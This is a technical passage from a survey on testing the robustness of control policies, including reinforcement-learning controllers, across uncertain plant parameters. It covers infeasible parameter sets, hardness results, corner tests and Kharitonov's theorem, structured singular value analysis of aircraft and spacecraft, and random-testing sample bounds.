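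A parameter set may also include plants on which every policy fails, and these failures give no information about the policy being tested. At $b = 0$, every policy fails because the input has no effect. Less obviously, if the actuator can deliver at most 1 unit of input and the run starts at $x = 5$, no policy can bring the state back when $b$ is below 0.5.

Infeasible plants also spoil training. So, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Solving Parameter-Robust Avoid Problems with Unknown Feasibility Using Reinforcement Learning*, study tasks where the policy must keep the plant out of unsafe states. The result $J(\pi, \theta)$ is 0 if policy $\pi$ stays safe under parameters $\theta$, and −1 if it doesn't. Training against the worst parameters in the whole set $\Theta$ means solving

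$$\max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in \Theta}\ J(\pi, \theta)$$

If even one $\theta$ in the set is infeasible, the inner minimum is −1 for every policy, so all policies tie. In a driving example, an adversary can choose an extreme snowstorm and a speed at which the car will lose its grip. A policy trained only on this case never learns to drive in good weather.

Their alternative is to look for the largest subset $\Theta'$ of the parameters on which safety is possible:

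$$\max_{\Theta' \subseteq \Theta} |\Theta'| \quad \text{subject to} \quad \max_{\pi}\ \min_{\theta \in \Theta'}\ J(\pi, \theta) = 0$$

Nobody knows this subset in advance, so the algorithm estimates it while it trains the policy. Because the plants are deterministic, one safe run proves a parameter feasible. An unsafe run is only weak evidence of infeasibility, because the policy may not be good enough yet. A classifier learns from the proven cases and recent runs. Training then draws parameters from three sources: the original distribution, the region the classifier still marks as infeasible (in case the policy can now solve them), and a store of feasible parameters on which the policy did badly.

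In simulated tasks, this method covered over 50% more hard conditions than the best existing method. In one task with Hopper, a one-legged robot, it learned to recover from a gap between two platforms after devoting a third of its samples to that region. The competing method that trained against an unrestricted adversary did better than expected from the theory. In three of the five environments, it came second at solving parameters that domain randomization could not. But because its training was unstable, it also failed on more of the parameters that domain randomization had solved than any other method did.

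These results rest on three training runs per method, and a parameter counts as feasible only if at least one of the tested methods kept the system safe under it. The parameters also include starting states, so the gains partly reflect tolerance to different starting states as well as different plants. The method also relies on plants being deterministic, because one safe run could be luck if there were random disturbances.

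### Limits set by instability and delay

Some plants are feasible but leave every policy little room for error. In "Respect the Unstable", Stein (2003) points out that most dangerous applications of automatic control involve plants that are unstable by themselves and diverge too fast for manual control. In "Understanding Robust Control Theory Via Stick Balancing", Leong and Doyle (2016) calculate how much instability and delay degrade control when a person balances a stick on one hand.

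They measure how strongly the loop amplifies errors in the observed position of the stick. Let $T$ be this amplification as a function of frequency, $\tau$ the delay from eye to hand, and $p$ the rate at which the stick falls, roughly $\sqrt{g/l}$ for effective length $l$. Then every stabilising linear controller satisfies

$$\max_\omega |T(j\omega)| \geq e^{\tau p}$$

To stabilise the stick, the loop must have $T = 1$ at the unstable pole $p$. The delay multiplies $T$ by $e^{-\tau p}$ there, so the rest of $T$ must equal $e^{\tau p}$ at $p$, and the peak of $|T|$ over all frequencies is at least that large. Watching a point below the effective length multiplies this lower bound by $|(p+q)/(p-q)|$, where $q = \sqrt{g/(l-l_0)}$ and $l_0$ is the height of the watched point. The table uses these formulas for a 0.1 kg stick and a 3.25 kg arm.

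| Effective length | Height of watched point | Delay | Smallest possible peak |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 1 m | 0.2 s | 1.9 |
| 1 m | 1 m | 0.3 s | 2.6 |
| 1 m | 1 m | 0.5 s | 4.9 |
| 0.5 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 s | 3.9 |
| 1 m | 0.5 m | 0.3 s | 15.8 |

Balancing a long stick while looking at its midpoint is much harder than balancing a stick half as long. The peak also limits the stability margin because, by the small-gain theorem, some relative change in the plant's response as small as 1 divided by the peak can destabilise the loop. That is 39% in the second row and about 6% in the last. No amount of training would let a controller tolerate every 10% change in the last setup, so a parameter set that required this would be infeasible.

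Xu, Lee and colleagues (2021), in *How Are Learned Perception-Based Controllers Impacted by the Limits of Robust Control?*, tested whether learned controllers follow the same pattern. They simulated a one-metre pole on a cart and varied how much of the pole's top was hidden from the camera. For each visible height and type of sensor, they trained a reinforcement-learning policy for up to 10,000 episodes. The table shows how often each policy kept the pole up for ten seconds.

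| Height of visible point | Exact position | Depth images | Colour images |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m | 100% | 100% | 58% |
| 0.9 m | 100% | 99% | 1% |
| 0.8 m | 100% | 69% | 0% |
| 0.7 m | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Noisier sensors did the most damage at heights where the theory predicts more amplification. But the fundamental limit doesn't explain the sudden failure at 0.7 m. By the formula that Xu and colleagues use, the smallest possible peak rises only from 2.9 at 0.8 m to 3.9 at 0.7 m. They also designed a classical controller from recordings of the full state. At 0.7 m it stabilised the pole from tilts of up to 6.5 degrees, and the tests began with tilts of less than 3 degrees. The plant could therefore be stabilised from at least some starting states, so the zero in the table also reflects a failure of learning.

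### Two easy plants, no common policy

Every plant in a set can be feasible on its own while no single policy handles all of them. Take a plant and a copy with its actuator wired backwards:

$$x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t) \qquad \text{and} \qquad x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) - u(t)$$

Each plant is easy to control on its own. The input $u = -1.1x$ brings the normal plant to zero in one step, and $u = 1.1x$ does the same for the reversed one. A linear policy $u = -kx$ stabilizes the normal plant only if $k$ is between 0.1 and 2.1, and the reversed plant only if $k$ is between −2.1 and −0.1, so no value of $k$ stabilizes both.

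An ordinary neural network without memory can't stabilise both plants either, because its output varies continuously with the state. On the normal plant, the input must be below $-0.1x$ for all small positive $x$. If it equalled $-0.1x$ at some state, the plant would stay there, and if it were always above that value, the deviation would keep growing. But on the reversed plant, an input below $-0.1x$ makes the deviation grow by more than 20% a step. A nonlinear policy with memory can apply an input, measure which way the state moves, and set the sign of its later inputs accordingly.

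This conflict doesn't arise in So and colleagues' formulation, because their policy receives the parameters as an input. Methods for finding one fixed policy have to assume that there is no such conflict. Pasdar and Adib Yaghmaie, for example, assume that a single linear gain stabilises every plant in the distribution, and note that this can hold if the plants are similar enough.

Two hardness results show how demanding this can be. Tsiamis, Ziemann and colleagues (2022), in *Learning to Control Linear Systems can be Hard*, hide a reversed connection at the end of a chain of $n$ states:

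$$x_1(t+1) = x_1(t) \pm \mu\, x_2(t) + w(t), \quad x_i(t+1) = \mu\, x_{i+1}(t), \quad x_n(t+1) = \mu\, u(t)$$

The coupling $\mu$ is below 1, so the input weakens at every link and reaches $x_2$ multiplied by $\mu^{n-1}$. A stabilising gain on $x_1$ must be negative if the uncertain sign is plus, and positive if it is minus. A learner therefore has to discover the sign from data in which the input's effect is almost invisible. To keep the probability of failure below $\delta$ on both plants, any algorithm needs at least

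$$N \geq \frac{1}{2\sigma_u^2}\,\mu^{-(2n-2)}\left(\frac{1-\mu}{\mu}\right)^2 \ln\frac{1}{3\delta}$$

samples, where $\sigma_u^2$ limits the average squared input. With $\mu = 0.5$, $\sigma_u^2 = 1$ and $\delta = 0.05$, this is about 240 samples for five states and 250,000 for ten. The construction depends on noise entering only at $x_1$, because noise in every state would excite the chain and make the sign easier to find.

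Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *On the Hardness of Learning to Stabilize Linear Systems*, removed this restriction. Their plants also have a chain, with coupling $v$, and noise in every state, but $x_1$ now grows by a factor $r > 1$ per step. In one of the two plants, the input reaches $x_1$ only through the chain. In the other it also acts on $x_1$ directly, with a small coefficient $m$. By the time the input has passed through the chain and arrived with strength $v^n$, the direct push has grown to $m\,r^{n-1}$, so even a tiny $m$ can dominate. Zeng and colleagues prove that one linear gain can stabilise both plants only if

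$$m < \left(\frac{2v}{r-1}\right)^n$$

For $r = 3$, $v = 0.5$ and ten states, the limit is about 0.001, so no single gain stabilises two plants that differ by 0.002 in one coefficient. When input and noise have equal variance, a learner needs at least a million samples to tell the plants apart reliably enough to stabilise either with 95% probability. In the simulations, the learner knew everything except this coefficient, and the data needed for a 90% success rate still grew exponentially with the number of states.

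The result applies to linear policies without memory, and many plants are much easier. *Stabilizing Linear Systems under Partial Observability* (Zhang, Nakahira and Qu, 2025) presents an algorithm whose data needs scale with the number of unstable modes instead of the number of states, provided that the controller can tolerate the neglected stable part. *Learning Stabilizing Policies via an Unstable Subspace Representation* (2025) saves data in a similar way. But the plants of Zeng and colleagues have only one unstable mode each, so having few unstable modes doesn't guarantee that learning is easy.

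So a small parameter set isn't automatically a fair test. Before blaming a fixed policy for failing on one plant, a tester should find another policy of the same kind that stabilises every plant in the set. This second policy can perform poorly, since it only needs to show that the set is feasible.

### Cost, regret and distance to instability

Even when the set is fair, which plant is worst depends on the measure. Let the cost be the long-run average of $x^2 + 1.85u^2$, with noise of variance 1. The policy $u = -0.6x$ is then optimal on the nominal plant. Its regret on any other plant is its cost minus the lowest cost any policy could achieve there. The last column gives the smallest percentage change in actuator gain that would make the loop unstable.

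| Growth factor $a$ | Actuator gain $b$ | Cost | Lowest possible cost | Regret | Change to instability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 (nominal) | 2.2 | 2.2 | 0 | 83% |
| 1.1 | 0.3 | **10.8** | 7.9 | 2.9 | 44% |
| 0.5 | 2.2 | 5.1 | 1.1 | **4.0** | 14% |
| 1.5 | 3.8 | 4.3 | 1.3 | 3.0 | **10%** |

Which plant is worst depends on whether we measure cost, how much a better policy could reduce that cost, or closeness to instability. The cost is highest at $b = 0.3$, but the actuator is so weak that even the best policy would have a cost of 7.9. At $b = 2.2$ the policy's cost is less than half as high, yet a better policy would cut it by almost 80%. The plant with $b = 3.8$ is the closest to instability, although it has the lowest cost of the three off-nominal plants.

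Cost is the right measure for someone affected by the controller's performance, and regret is more useful for finding where better training could help. Distance to instability shows where a further change in the plant would be most dangerous, but the ranking depends on whether the change is measured as a percentage or in absolute terms. In absolute terms, the gain has to change by 0.13 at $b = 0.3$, by 0.30 at $b = 2.2$ and by 0.37 at $b = 3.8$, which reverses their order by percentage. A percentage suits an actuator that loses a fraction of its strength, and an absolute change suits an error of fixed size.

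Regret is also the hardest of the three to measure. For a linear plant with quadratic cost, solving one equation gives the lowest possible cost. For nonlinear plants, measuring regret requires finding the best policy for every plant in the set. Training methods use shortcuts, which So and colleagues describe. PAIRED trains a second policy and estimates regret as the difference between the two policies' results. If both fail on a difficult but feasible plant, the estimated regret is zero, so the method misses the plant where improvement matters most. FARR trains a new policy for each plant it evaluates, which takes a lot of computation, and that policy may still not be the best one.

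A tester can estimate the distance to instability without the best policy or even a model of the plant. *Robust Model-free Reinforcement Learning with Multi-objective Bayesian Optimization* (2019) describes how to estimate a delay margin by experiment. The tester starts the plant near its equilibrium, delays the policy's measurements by a chosen amount, and checks whether the trajectory is stable. Repeating this with longer and shorter delays narrows down the limit, and the same procedure works for the gain margin. The runs have to be long enough to reveal instability that develops slowly.

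## Are the corners the worst plants? Analysis with linear models

When the parameter set is a box, the usual shortcut is to test only its corners. A box with $n$ parameters has $2^n$ corners, so five parameters give 32 plants to test and twelve give 4,096.

Before flight tests, the European aerospace industry must clear an aircraft's flight control laws, the rules that turn pilot commands and sensor readings into movements of the control surfaces. Clearance means proving to the authorities that the aircraft keeps a sufficient margin from instability for every allowed combination of parameters. *Clearance of the VAAC Harrier CL002 Flight Control Law Using μ-Analysis Techniques*, by Bates, Kureemun and Mannchen, describes the industry's standard procedure, in which engineers evaluate each requirement at every corner and repeat this over a grid of flight conditions. The Harrier study had five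 uncertain parameters: the position of the centre of gravity, the moment of inertia in pitch, and three aerodynamic coefficients that could each be off by 20%.

A corner test finds the worst plant only if no plant inside the box is worse than the worst corner. Whether this holds depends on how the parameters enter the loop.

### When the corners are enough

In the one-state example, the closed-loop factor $a - 0.6b$ is linear in both parameters. The magnitude of a linear function over a box is always largest at a corner, so evaluating the factor at the four corners is enough to find the worst plant.

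With more states, stability depends on the roots of a polynomial. Encyclopedia of Mathematics' *Kharitonov polynomial theory* sets out the best-known result, which V. L. Kharitonov published in 1978. A linear loop in continuous time has a characteristic polynomial

$$p(s) = a_0 + a_1 s + a_2 s^2 + \dots + a_n s^n$$

and is stable when all its roots have negative real parts. Suppose that each coefficient $a_i$ can lie anywhere between $a_i^-$ and $a_i^+$, independently of the others. By Kharitonov's theorem, every polynomial in this family is stable if and only if these four are:

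$$\begin{aligned}
p_1 &= a_0^- + a_1^- s + a_2^+ s^2 + a_3^+ s^3 + \dots\\
p_2 &= a_0^+ + a_1^+ s + a_2^- s^2 + a_3^- s^3 + \dots\\
p_3 &= a_0^+ + a_1^- s + a_2^- s^2 + a_3^+ s^3 + \dots\\
p_4 &= a_0^- + a_1^+ s + a_2^+ s^2 + a_3^- s^3 + \dots
\end{aligned}$$

The pattern of signs repeats every four terms. All four polynomials are corners of the box of coefficients, and four are enough for any degree. A cubic with leading coefficient 1 shows why the theorem is plausible. It is stable when its coefficients are positive and $a_1 a_2 > a_0$, so the hardest case is $p_3$, which combines the smallest $a_1$ and $a_2$ with the largest $a_0$.

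Standard proofs assume that the leading coefficient never reaches zero. It can reach zero in practice, for example when an actuator's lag may be negligible. *Kharitonov’s Theorem with Degree Drop* (2025) gives an elementary proof that covers this case too.

Kharitonov's theorem assumes that the coefficients of the characteristic polynomial vary independently, but a mass or a length usually appears in several of them at once. For example, the cubic $s^3 + s^2 + (q+1)s + q$ is stable for every $q$ between 1 and 4, because $q + 1$ is always greater than $q$. Treating $a_1 = q + 1$ and $a_0 = q$ as independent intervals also allows $a_1 = 2$ with $a_0 = 4$, which is unstable, so the test fails a stable loop. A pass is still trustworthy, because the intervals contain every real plant. The four-polynomial test is for continuous-time loops and doesn't carry over to discrete-time ones in general.

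If the coefficients are affine functions of the parameters (a constant plus a weighted sum), the edge theorem applies. The whole family is stable if and only if every edge of the set of coefficients is stable. Each edge is a problem with one parameter, but a box with five parameters has 80 edges, and one with twelve has 24,576.

Another route to a corner test uses a single Lyapunov function for the whole box. Let the closed loop be $s(t+1) = A(\theta)\,s(t)$, with $A$ affine in the parameters $\theta$, and let $V(s) = s^\top P s$ for a positive-definite matrix $P$. Suppose that the same $P$ satisfies

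$$A_i^\top P A_i - P \prec 0$$

at every corner $A_i$, which means that $V$ decreases at every corner. It then decreases on every plant in the box. The next state on an interior plant is a weighted average of the next states on the corner plants, and because $V$ is convex, its value at an average can't exceed the largest of the values being averaged.

This argument doesn't assume that the parameters stay fixed, so it also covers parameters that change at every step. However, the same $P$ must work at every corner, and such a $P$ may not exist even when every plant is stable. Finding $P$ is a convex optimisation problem. Garulli, Masi and colleagues developed methods of this kind for flight control in *Lyapunov-based robustness analysis for clearance problems*. Neural networks can also serve as Lyapunov functions when the policy is nonlinear.

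The affine condition often requires care. The torque on a pendulum is divided by $ml^2$, so the loop is affine in $1/(ml^2)$ but not in the mass $m$ or the length $l$. Discretizing a continuous-time plant also usually makes the loop non-affine.

### Stable corners around an unstable plant

Without a common Lyapunov function, stable corners prove little. The two matrices from the previous section's switching example, each with a spectral radius of 0.5, also defeat the corner test for plants that never change:

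$$A_0 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 2\\ 0 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}, \qquad A_1 = \begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 0\\ 2 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

Let one parameter $\theta$ move the loop in a straight line from $A_0$ at $\theta = 0$ to $A_1$ at $\theta = 1$. The midpoint is

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.5 & 1\\ 1 & 0.5\end{pmatrix}$$

with eigenvalues 1.5 and −0.5, so deviations grow by 50% a step. In general the eigenvalues are $0.5 \pm 2\sqrt{\theta(1-\theta)}$, and the loop is unstable for every $\theta$ between 0.067 and 0.933. Both corners pass easily, yet 87% of the range between them is unstable.

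The problem comes from the product $\theta(1-\theta)$. At either end of the range of $\theta$, one state influences the other but not the reverse, so a deviation cannot reinforce itself. In between, the states influence each other, and the product of the two influences determines how a deviation grows. This product makes the characteristic polynomial non-affine in $\theta$, even though every entry of the matrix is affine.

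Zahreddine calls it a natural conjecture that a family of matrices is stable whenever its corner matrices are, and notes that this is true if the corner matrices are symmetric. In discrete time, this is because the spectral radius of a symmetric matrix equals the most it can stretch any vector, and averaging matrices can't raise that above the largest value among them. But closed-loop matrices are rarely symmetric. *Stability of a polytope of matrices* (Barmish, Fu and Saleh, 1988) gives counterexamples to three conjectures that would have extended the results for polynomials to matrices.

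In their study of a Harrier aircraft model, Bates and colleagues found that the plant with the worst stability margin was not at a corner at three of the seven flight conditions (110, 90 and 60 knots). The table compares the worst corner with the worst plant overall at 110 knots, with each parameter scaled to range from −1 to 1.

| Parameter | Worst corner | Worst plant found |
|---|---|---|
| Pitch damping | 1 | 0.98 |
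| Pitch stiffness | 1 | 1.00 |
| Tailplane effectiveness | 1 | 1 |
| Moment of inertia | −1 | 0.09 |
| Centre of gravity | 1 | 0.14 |

The moment of inertia and the centre of gravity were near the middle of their ranges, and a sensitivity analysis ranked both among the three parameters that most affect the margin. The corner test was therefore slightly optimistic, and Bates and colleagues had to enlarge their plot to show the difference. For another requirement, which limits how fast any unstable motion may grow, the corners gave almost the same answer as the more thorough analysis.

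A second Harrier study, *Harrier Aircraft Control Law Clearance Analysis Using a Bifurcation-Based Method*, found larger discrepancies. Lowenberg and Jones varied one parameter at a time across its range and tracked the stability margin. At 200 knots, the worst centre of gravity was about 0.7 on the same scale. They rounded this to 1 because the task called for corners only, but still found violations at three flight conditions that the standard method had cleared.

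An important difference was the shape of the parameter set. The standard method applied all three aerodynamic errors at once but scaled each one down, on the argument that three extreme errors are unlikely to coincide. Lowenberg and Jones also tried one or two errors at closer to full strength, and the results were almost always worse. So a corner test can also miss the worst plant because the chosen parameter set excludes it.

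### The structured singular value

The analysis that found the interior plants on the Harrier uses the structured singular value, $\mu$, which measures how far all the parameters can vary simultaneously before the loop reaches its stability limit.

The first step is to separate what is known from what is uncertain. In the one-state example, write the actuator gain as $b = 1 + 0.5\delta$, so that $\delta$ between −1 and 1 covers the range from 0.5 to 1.5. The loop becomes

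$$x(t+1) = 0.5\,x(t) + w(t), \qquad z(t) = -0.3\,x(t), \qquad w(t) = \delta\, z(t)$$

where $w$ is now the signal from the uncertain part instead of noise. Everything except $\delta$ is fixed and known. At frequency $\omega$, the known part multiplies a sine wave by $M = -0.3/(e^{j\omega} - 0.5)$, and the uncertain part multiplies it by $\delta$. When $M\delta = 1$, the wave returns exactly as it left and keeps going with no outside input. The loop is then at its stability limit.

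With several parameters, $M$ is a matrix and $\Delta$ is a diagonal matrix with the scaled parameters $\delta_i$ on its diagonal. The condition becomes that $I - M\Delta$ is singular, and for real parameters the definition is

$$\mu(M) = \frac{1}{\min\{\max_i |\delta_i| \,:\, \det(I - M\Delta) = 0\}}$$

or zero if no $\Delta$ makes the matrix singular. If the loop is stable at the nominal plant, the largest $\mu$ over all frequencies gives the margin. The box can grow to $1/\mu$ times its size before it touches an unstable plant.

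For the one-state example, $M\delta = 1$ has a real solution at only two frequencies. The solution is $\delta = -1.67$ at $\omega = 0$ and $\delta = 5$ at $\omega = \pi$. The peak of $\mu$ is therefore 0.6 and the margin is 1.67, which puts the nearest unstable plant at $b = 1/6$, as before. If the growth factor can also vary by 0.25 either way, $\mu$ rises to 1.1. The loop then stays stable only within 91% of each parameter's range, so some plants in the box are unstable. For the matrices $A_0$ and $A_1$, with $A_0$ as the nominal plant and $\theta$ as the uncertain parameter, $\mu$ is about 15 and the smallest destabilising change is 0.067, which a test of only the two ends would miss.

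In the one-state example, $\mu$ is zero at every frequency except $\omega = 0$ and $\omega = \pi$, so a program that checks a grid of frequencies and skips those two would wrongly report an unlimited margin. Bates and colleagues recommend a separate check along the real axis, which includes zero frequency, because the margin can jump there.

In *Modeling, robust control synthesis and worst-case analysis for an on-orbit servicing mission*, Rodrigues, Preda and colleagues (2022) applied the method to a spacecraft that captures another with a robotic arm. The mass and inertia of the captured spacecraft were uncertain, as were the vibration frequencies of the flexible solar arrays. They computed $\mu$ for 330 configurations during the mission. It peaked at just under 0.79, soon after the first docking, so the controller could tolerate 26% more uncertainty than they had assumed. They then modelled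 the docking mechanism as a spring and tried 300 values of its stiffness. The critical stiffness was again between the ends of the range, and there $\mu$ reached 1.04, which guarantees stability for only 96% of the assumed uncertainty.

### Bounds, and why the exact value is out of reach

The figures for the spacecraft are upper bounds on $\mu$, because computing $\mu$ exactly is very hard. Programs instead bracket it between two numbers.

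A lower bound comes from finding a plant that fails. If some combination of parameters with all $|\delta_i| \leq 0.8$ destabilises the loop, then $\mu$ is at least 1.25, and the combination itself shows the engineer what goes wrong. An upper bound is a proof that covers every plant in a box. One common version multiplies the signals by a matrix $D$ that leaves $\Delta$ unchanged, which gives

$$\mu(M) \leq \min_D\, \bar\sigma(D M D^{-1})$$

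where $\bar\sigma$ is the largest factor by which a matrix can stretch a vector. If the upper bound is below 1 at every frequency, every plant in the box is stable. If the lower bound is above 1 at some frequency, at least one plant is not. When 1 lies between the two bounds, the question remains open. The spacecraft's 1.04 is such a case, because an upper bound above 1 doesn't prove that any plant in the set is unstable.

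Braatz, Young and colleagues proved in *Computational Complexity of μ Calculation* that deciding whether $\mu$ exceeds a given number is NP-hard when some or all of the uncertain quantities are real parameters. This means that no known algorithm can solve every case in time that grows polynomially with the size of the problem, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. Their proof starts from maximising a quadratic function over a box, which is known to be hard if the function curves upwards in some directions and downwards in others. They build a loop whose uncertain parameters are the variables of that problem, so a fast way to compute $\mu$ would also give a fast way to solve the quadratic problem.

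Fu's *The Real Structured Singular Value is Hardly Approximable* shows that even a rough estimate of $\mu$ is NP-hard to compute when the parameters are real. Deciding whether $\mu$ is exactly zero is already NP-hard. An upper bound guaranteed to lie within some factor of $\mu$, however large, would be zero exactly when $\mu$ is zero, so computing such a bound is just as hard. The same reasoning applies to lower bounds.

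These theorems concern constructed worst cases, and Fu stresses that algorithms may do well in practice. In benchmarks by the French aerospace laboratory ONERA, the best methods for computing lower bounds were very accurate and very fast. On the Harrier, the corner test was faster than $\mu$-analysis for a small number of uncertainties, but its computing time grew exponentially with their number, and $\mu$-analysis was faster beyond about eight.

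### A pendulum policy with a moving equilibrium

For a neural-network policy, the larger problem is the linear model itself. Bates and colleagues mention that their model keeps the nominal aircraft's linearisation even when the parameters change. Kim (2022), in *Improved Robustness Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Embedded Control Systems*, measured how large the errors from a linear model can be with a learned policy.

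Kim trained a policy to balance a pendulum using DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient), an actor-critic algorithm. The policy receives the pendulum's angular velocity and the sine and cosine of its angle, and can apply a torque of up to 2 newton-metres. The uncertain parameters are the pendulum's mass and length.

A neural network rarely outputs exactly zero torque when the pendulum is exactly upright. The pendulum instead comes to rest at a slight tilt $\theta_{eq}$, where the torque balances gravity:

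$$u(\theta_{eq}) = -m g l \sin\theta_{eq}$$

Both $m$ and $l$ appear in this equation, so a heavier or longer pendulum comes to rest at a different angle. The policy's slope at that angle determines stability, and it may differ from the slope at the old angle. The usual analysis changes $m$ and $l$ in the equations of motion but keeps the policy's slope from the old angle.

Kim examined masses from 0.7 to 3 kg and lengths from 0.75 to 1.25 m. The usual analysis classified every plant in this region as stable, although a significant part of the region was unstable. The result was the same when Kim moved the nominal plant to 2 kg and 1 m, very close to the true stability limit.

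Kim's improvement estimates how far the equilibrium moves. If $F_x$ and $F_p$ are the slopes of the closed-loop dynamics with respect to the state and the parameters, a small parameter change $\delta p$ shifts the equilibrium by approximately

$$\delta x_{eq} = -F_x^{-1} F_p\, \delta p$$

We can then estimate the policy's slope at the new angle from its second derivatives. The table compares the results around the plant with a mass of 2 kg and a length of 1 m. Each number is the smallest destabilising change, with mass in kilograms and length in metres.

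| Method | Smallest destabilising change |
|---|---|
| Usual linearisation | none in the region |
| Linearisation with the shift, exact | about 1.7 |
| Linearisation with the shift, sampling algorithm for $\mu$ | about 1.9 |
| True value | about 0.2 |

The sampling algorithm overestimated the exact answer for the improved linear model by about 12%, but the model itself overestimated the true value more than eightfold, so a better algorithm for $\mu$ would have made almost no difference. A change of 1.7 is also far outside any reasonable parameter set. It would nearly double the mass, whereas the true limit is within 10% of the nominal mass and 20% of the nominal length.

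Kim attributes most of the remaining error to the policy's steep slope. The torque changes abruptly with the state, which causes large shifts in the equilibrium, so an estimate based on derivatives at one angle is soon wrong at another. The torque limit makes this worse. At 2 kg and 1 m, the full 2 newton-metres can hold the pendulum at a tilt of no more than about 6 degrees, compared with 24 degrees for the training plant. If the policy reaches the torque limit within a few degrees, its slope at the nominal angle is valid only over that range.

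The one-state plant shows the same failure in its simplest form. With a constant load $d$, nominally zero, the plant becomes $x(t+1) = 1.1\,x(t) + u(t) + d$. The policy is $u = -x$ for $x$ between −0.1 and 0.1, and outside that range the input stays at its limit of 0.1 in magnitude. At $x = 0$ the closed-loop factor is 0.1, which looks extremely stable. The load doesn't appear in this factor, so a linear analysis at $x = 0$ finds no load that could destabilise the loop. But the load moves the equilibrium to $d/0.9$, and above $d = 0.09$ the policy can no longer balance the load, so the equilibrium disappears and $x$ drifts away. Kim's correction would not help here, because the policy is linear near $x = 0$ and its second derivative there is zero.

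These errors come from linearising at the wrong equilibrium. Kim also linearised to calculate the true stability limit, but at the correct equilibrium for each mass and length. This is easy with two parameters, but with a dozen it means solving for the equilibrium and differentiating the network at a huge number of plants, which $\mu$-analysis was supposed to avoid. A small $\mu$ computed from one linearisation of a neural policy is therefore weak evidence of robustness unless every plant in the set has the same equilibrium, and even then the result is only local.

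Kim suggests that limiting abrupt changes in the policy's output would make the loop more robust. This is plausible, but the study covers only one policy, with no smoother one for comparison. Kim's later paper, *Practical Bounds of Dynamic System Simulator for Stability Verification* (2025), replaces the linear model with bounds on simulated trajectories, but only for a pendulum of fixed mass and length.

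### The largest set that meets the requirements

The parametric safety margin that Crespo and colleagues developed at NASA, the size of the largest acceptable set around the nominal plant, doesn't need a linear model. For a box whose half-widths are proportional to $m_1, \dots, m_n$, finding it means solving

$$\alpha = \min_p\, \max_i \frac{|p_i - \bar p_i|}{m_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad g(p) \geq 0$$

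where $\bar p$ is the nominal plant and $g(p) \geq 0$ marks a violation. The margin is $\alpha$ times the length of the vector $m$. If stability is the only requirement and the loop is linear, $\alpha$ is the same quantity as $1/\mu$. But $g$ can also come from a nonlinear simulation and express any requirement, such as a limit on settling time. The method needs only the ability to simulate the closed loop, so it would apply to a neural network without modification. What it gives up is the upper bound on $\mu$, which proves that no closer failure exists.

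Crespo and colleagues compared eleven controllers that other researchers had designed for a well-known test problem from 1990. In this problem, a spring joins two masses, an actuator pushes one of them, and a sensor measures the position of the other. The uncertain parameters were the two masses, the spring's stiffness and nonlinearity, the actuator lag and the loop gain. A controller had to keep the loop stable, settle within 15 seconds of an impulse, and stay within a limit on its input. The table gives results for five of the controllers. It expresses the safety margin for stability as the largest change in each mass, with the other parameters varying in proportion.

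| Controller | Gain margin | Phase margin | Change in mass with stability kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| D | 15.1 dB | 57° | 28% |
| W2 | 6.0 dB | 34° | 37% |
| F | 5.2 dB | 24° | 21% |
| H | 3.4 dB | 25° | 25% |
| B2 | 2.8 dB | 27° | 22% |

Controller D has by far the best gain and phase margins, but W2 tolerates larger changes in the physical parameters. Similarly, F has a larger gain margin than H but tolerates smaller parameter changes. Crespo and colleagues conclude that the classical margins are unreliable here because they don't reflect how the plant depends on its parameters.

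The other two requirements change the ranking. Only three of the eleven controllers meet all three requirements even at the nominal plant, and D and W2 are not among them. B2 is the best of the three, but it settles too slowly once each mass changes by more than about 1.9%, compared with a margin of 22% for stability alone.

The same calculation gives an upper bound on the probability of failure. Every plant inside the largest acceptable box passes, so the probability of failure is at most the probability of drawing a plant outside it. This bound is of little use when the box is small. Crespo and colleagues sampled plants from one assumed parameter distribution and estimated that B2 would violate at least one requirement on 87% of plants.

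*New Analysis Techniques for Clearance of Flight Control Laws* (Selier, Fielding and colleagues, 2004) describes a project in which European companies and universities compared five methods, including $\mu$-analysis, with the industry's own. Flight clearance also uses a measure based on scaling a region, but here the region is a forbidden zone around the point that marks instability on a frequency-response plot. For each plant, an analyst scales the zone until it just touches the response, and a scale factor below 1 is a violation. The zone's boundaries come from practical experience instead of theory, so a small violation doesn't automatically restrict how the aircraft may fly.

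A later European project, COFCLUO, worked on methods for clearing civil aircraft. According to CORDIS's *Final Report Summary*, Airbus relied mainly on grids and random sampling, and wanted either a faster way to find the worst cases or proof for a continuous region instead of a finite set of points. The project developed both. Its search methods run on the full nonlinear simulation, so any violation they find is real, but they may miss some. Its proof methods can clear a whole region, but a failed proof doesn't settle whether the region is safe, and even a successful one can be wrong if the simplified aircraft model isn't accurate enough.

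## Searching for the worst plant by simulation

A simulator can test a neural-network policy on a nonlinear plant without linearising either of them. Each test takes a vector of plant parameters $\theta$, simulates one run of the closed loop (a rollout), and reduces it to a score $J(\theta)$, such as the largest deviation from the operating point. A search algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next $\theta$. If a high score is bad and $\Theta$ is the parameter set, the aim is to solve

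$$\max_{\theta \in \Theta} J(\theta)$$

Researchers call the search falsification when it stops at the first run that violates a requirement. A search that finds no violation is evidence that the controller meets the requirement, but the strength of that evidence depends on how the tester chose the plants.

### What random testing can establish

The simplest approach is to draw plants at random. In the one-state example with the policy $u = -0.6x$, let the actuator gain $b$ be uniform between 0.16 and 1.8. The loop is unstable below 1/6, so about 0.4% of the plants are unstable. The probability that 100 draws miss all of them is

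$$(1 - 0.0041)^{100} \approx 0.67$$

or about two in three. A tester needs 736 draws for a 95% chance of hitting at least one.

The same reasoning gives a general bound. Suppose that more than a share $\varepsilon$ of the plants fail. Then $N$ independent draws all pass with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^N$. If that is no more than a small number $\delta$, a tester who sees $N$ passes and no failure can conclude with confidence $1-\delta$ that at most a share $\varepsilon$ of the plants fail. Solving for $N$ gives

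$$N \geq \frac{\ln(1/\delta)}{\ln\big(1/(1-\varepsilon)\big)}$$

For $\varepsilon = 0.1\%$ and $\delta = 10^{-6}$, this is 13,809 runs. The number of parameters doesn't appear in the formula, so the same number of runs is enough for one parameter or a hundred. Making $\varepsilon$ ten times smaller takes about ten times as many runs. Confidence has a much smaller effect, since lowering it to 99% would only reduce the 13,809 runs to 4,603.

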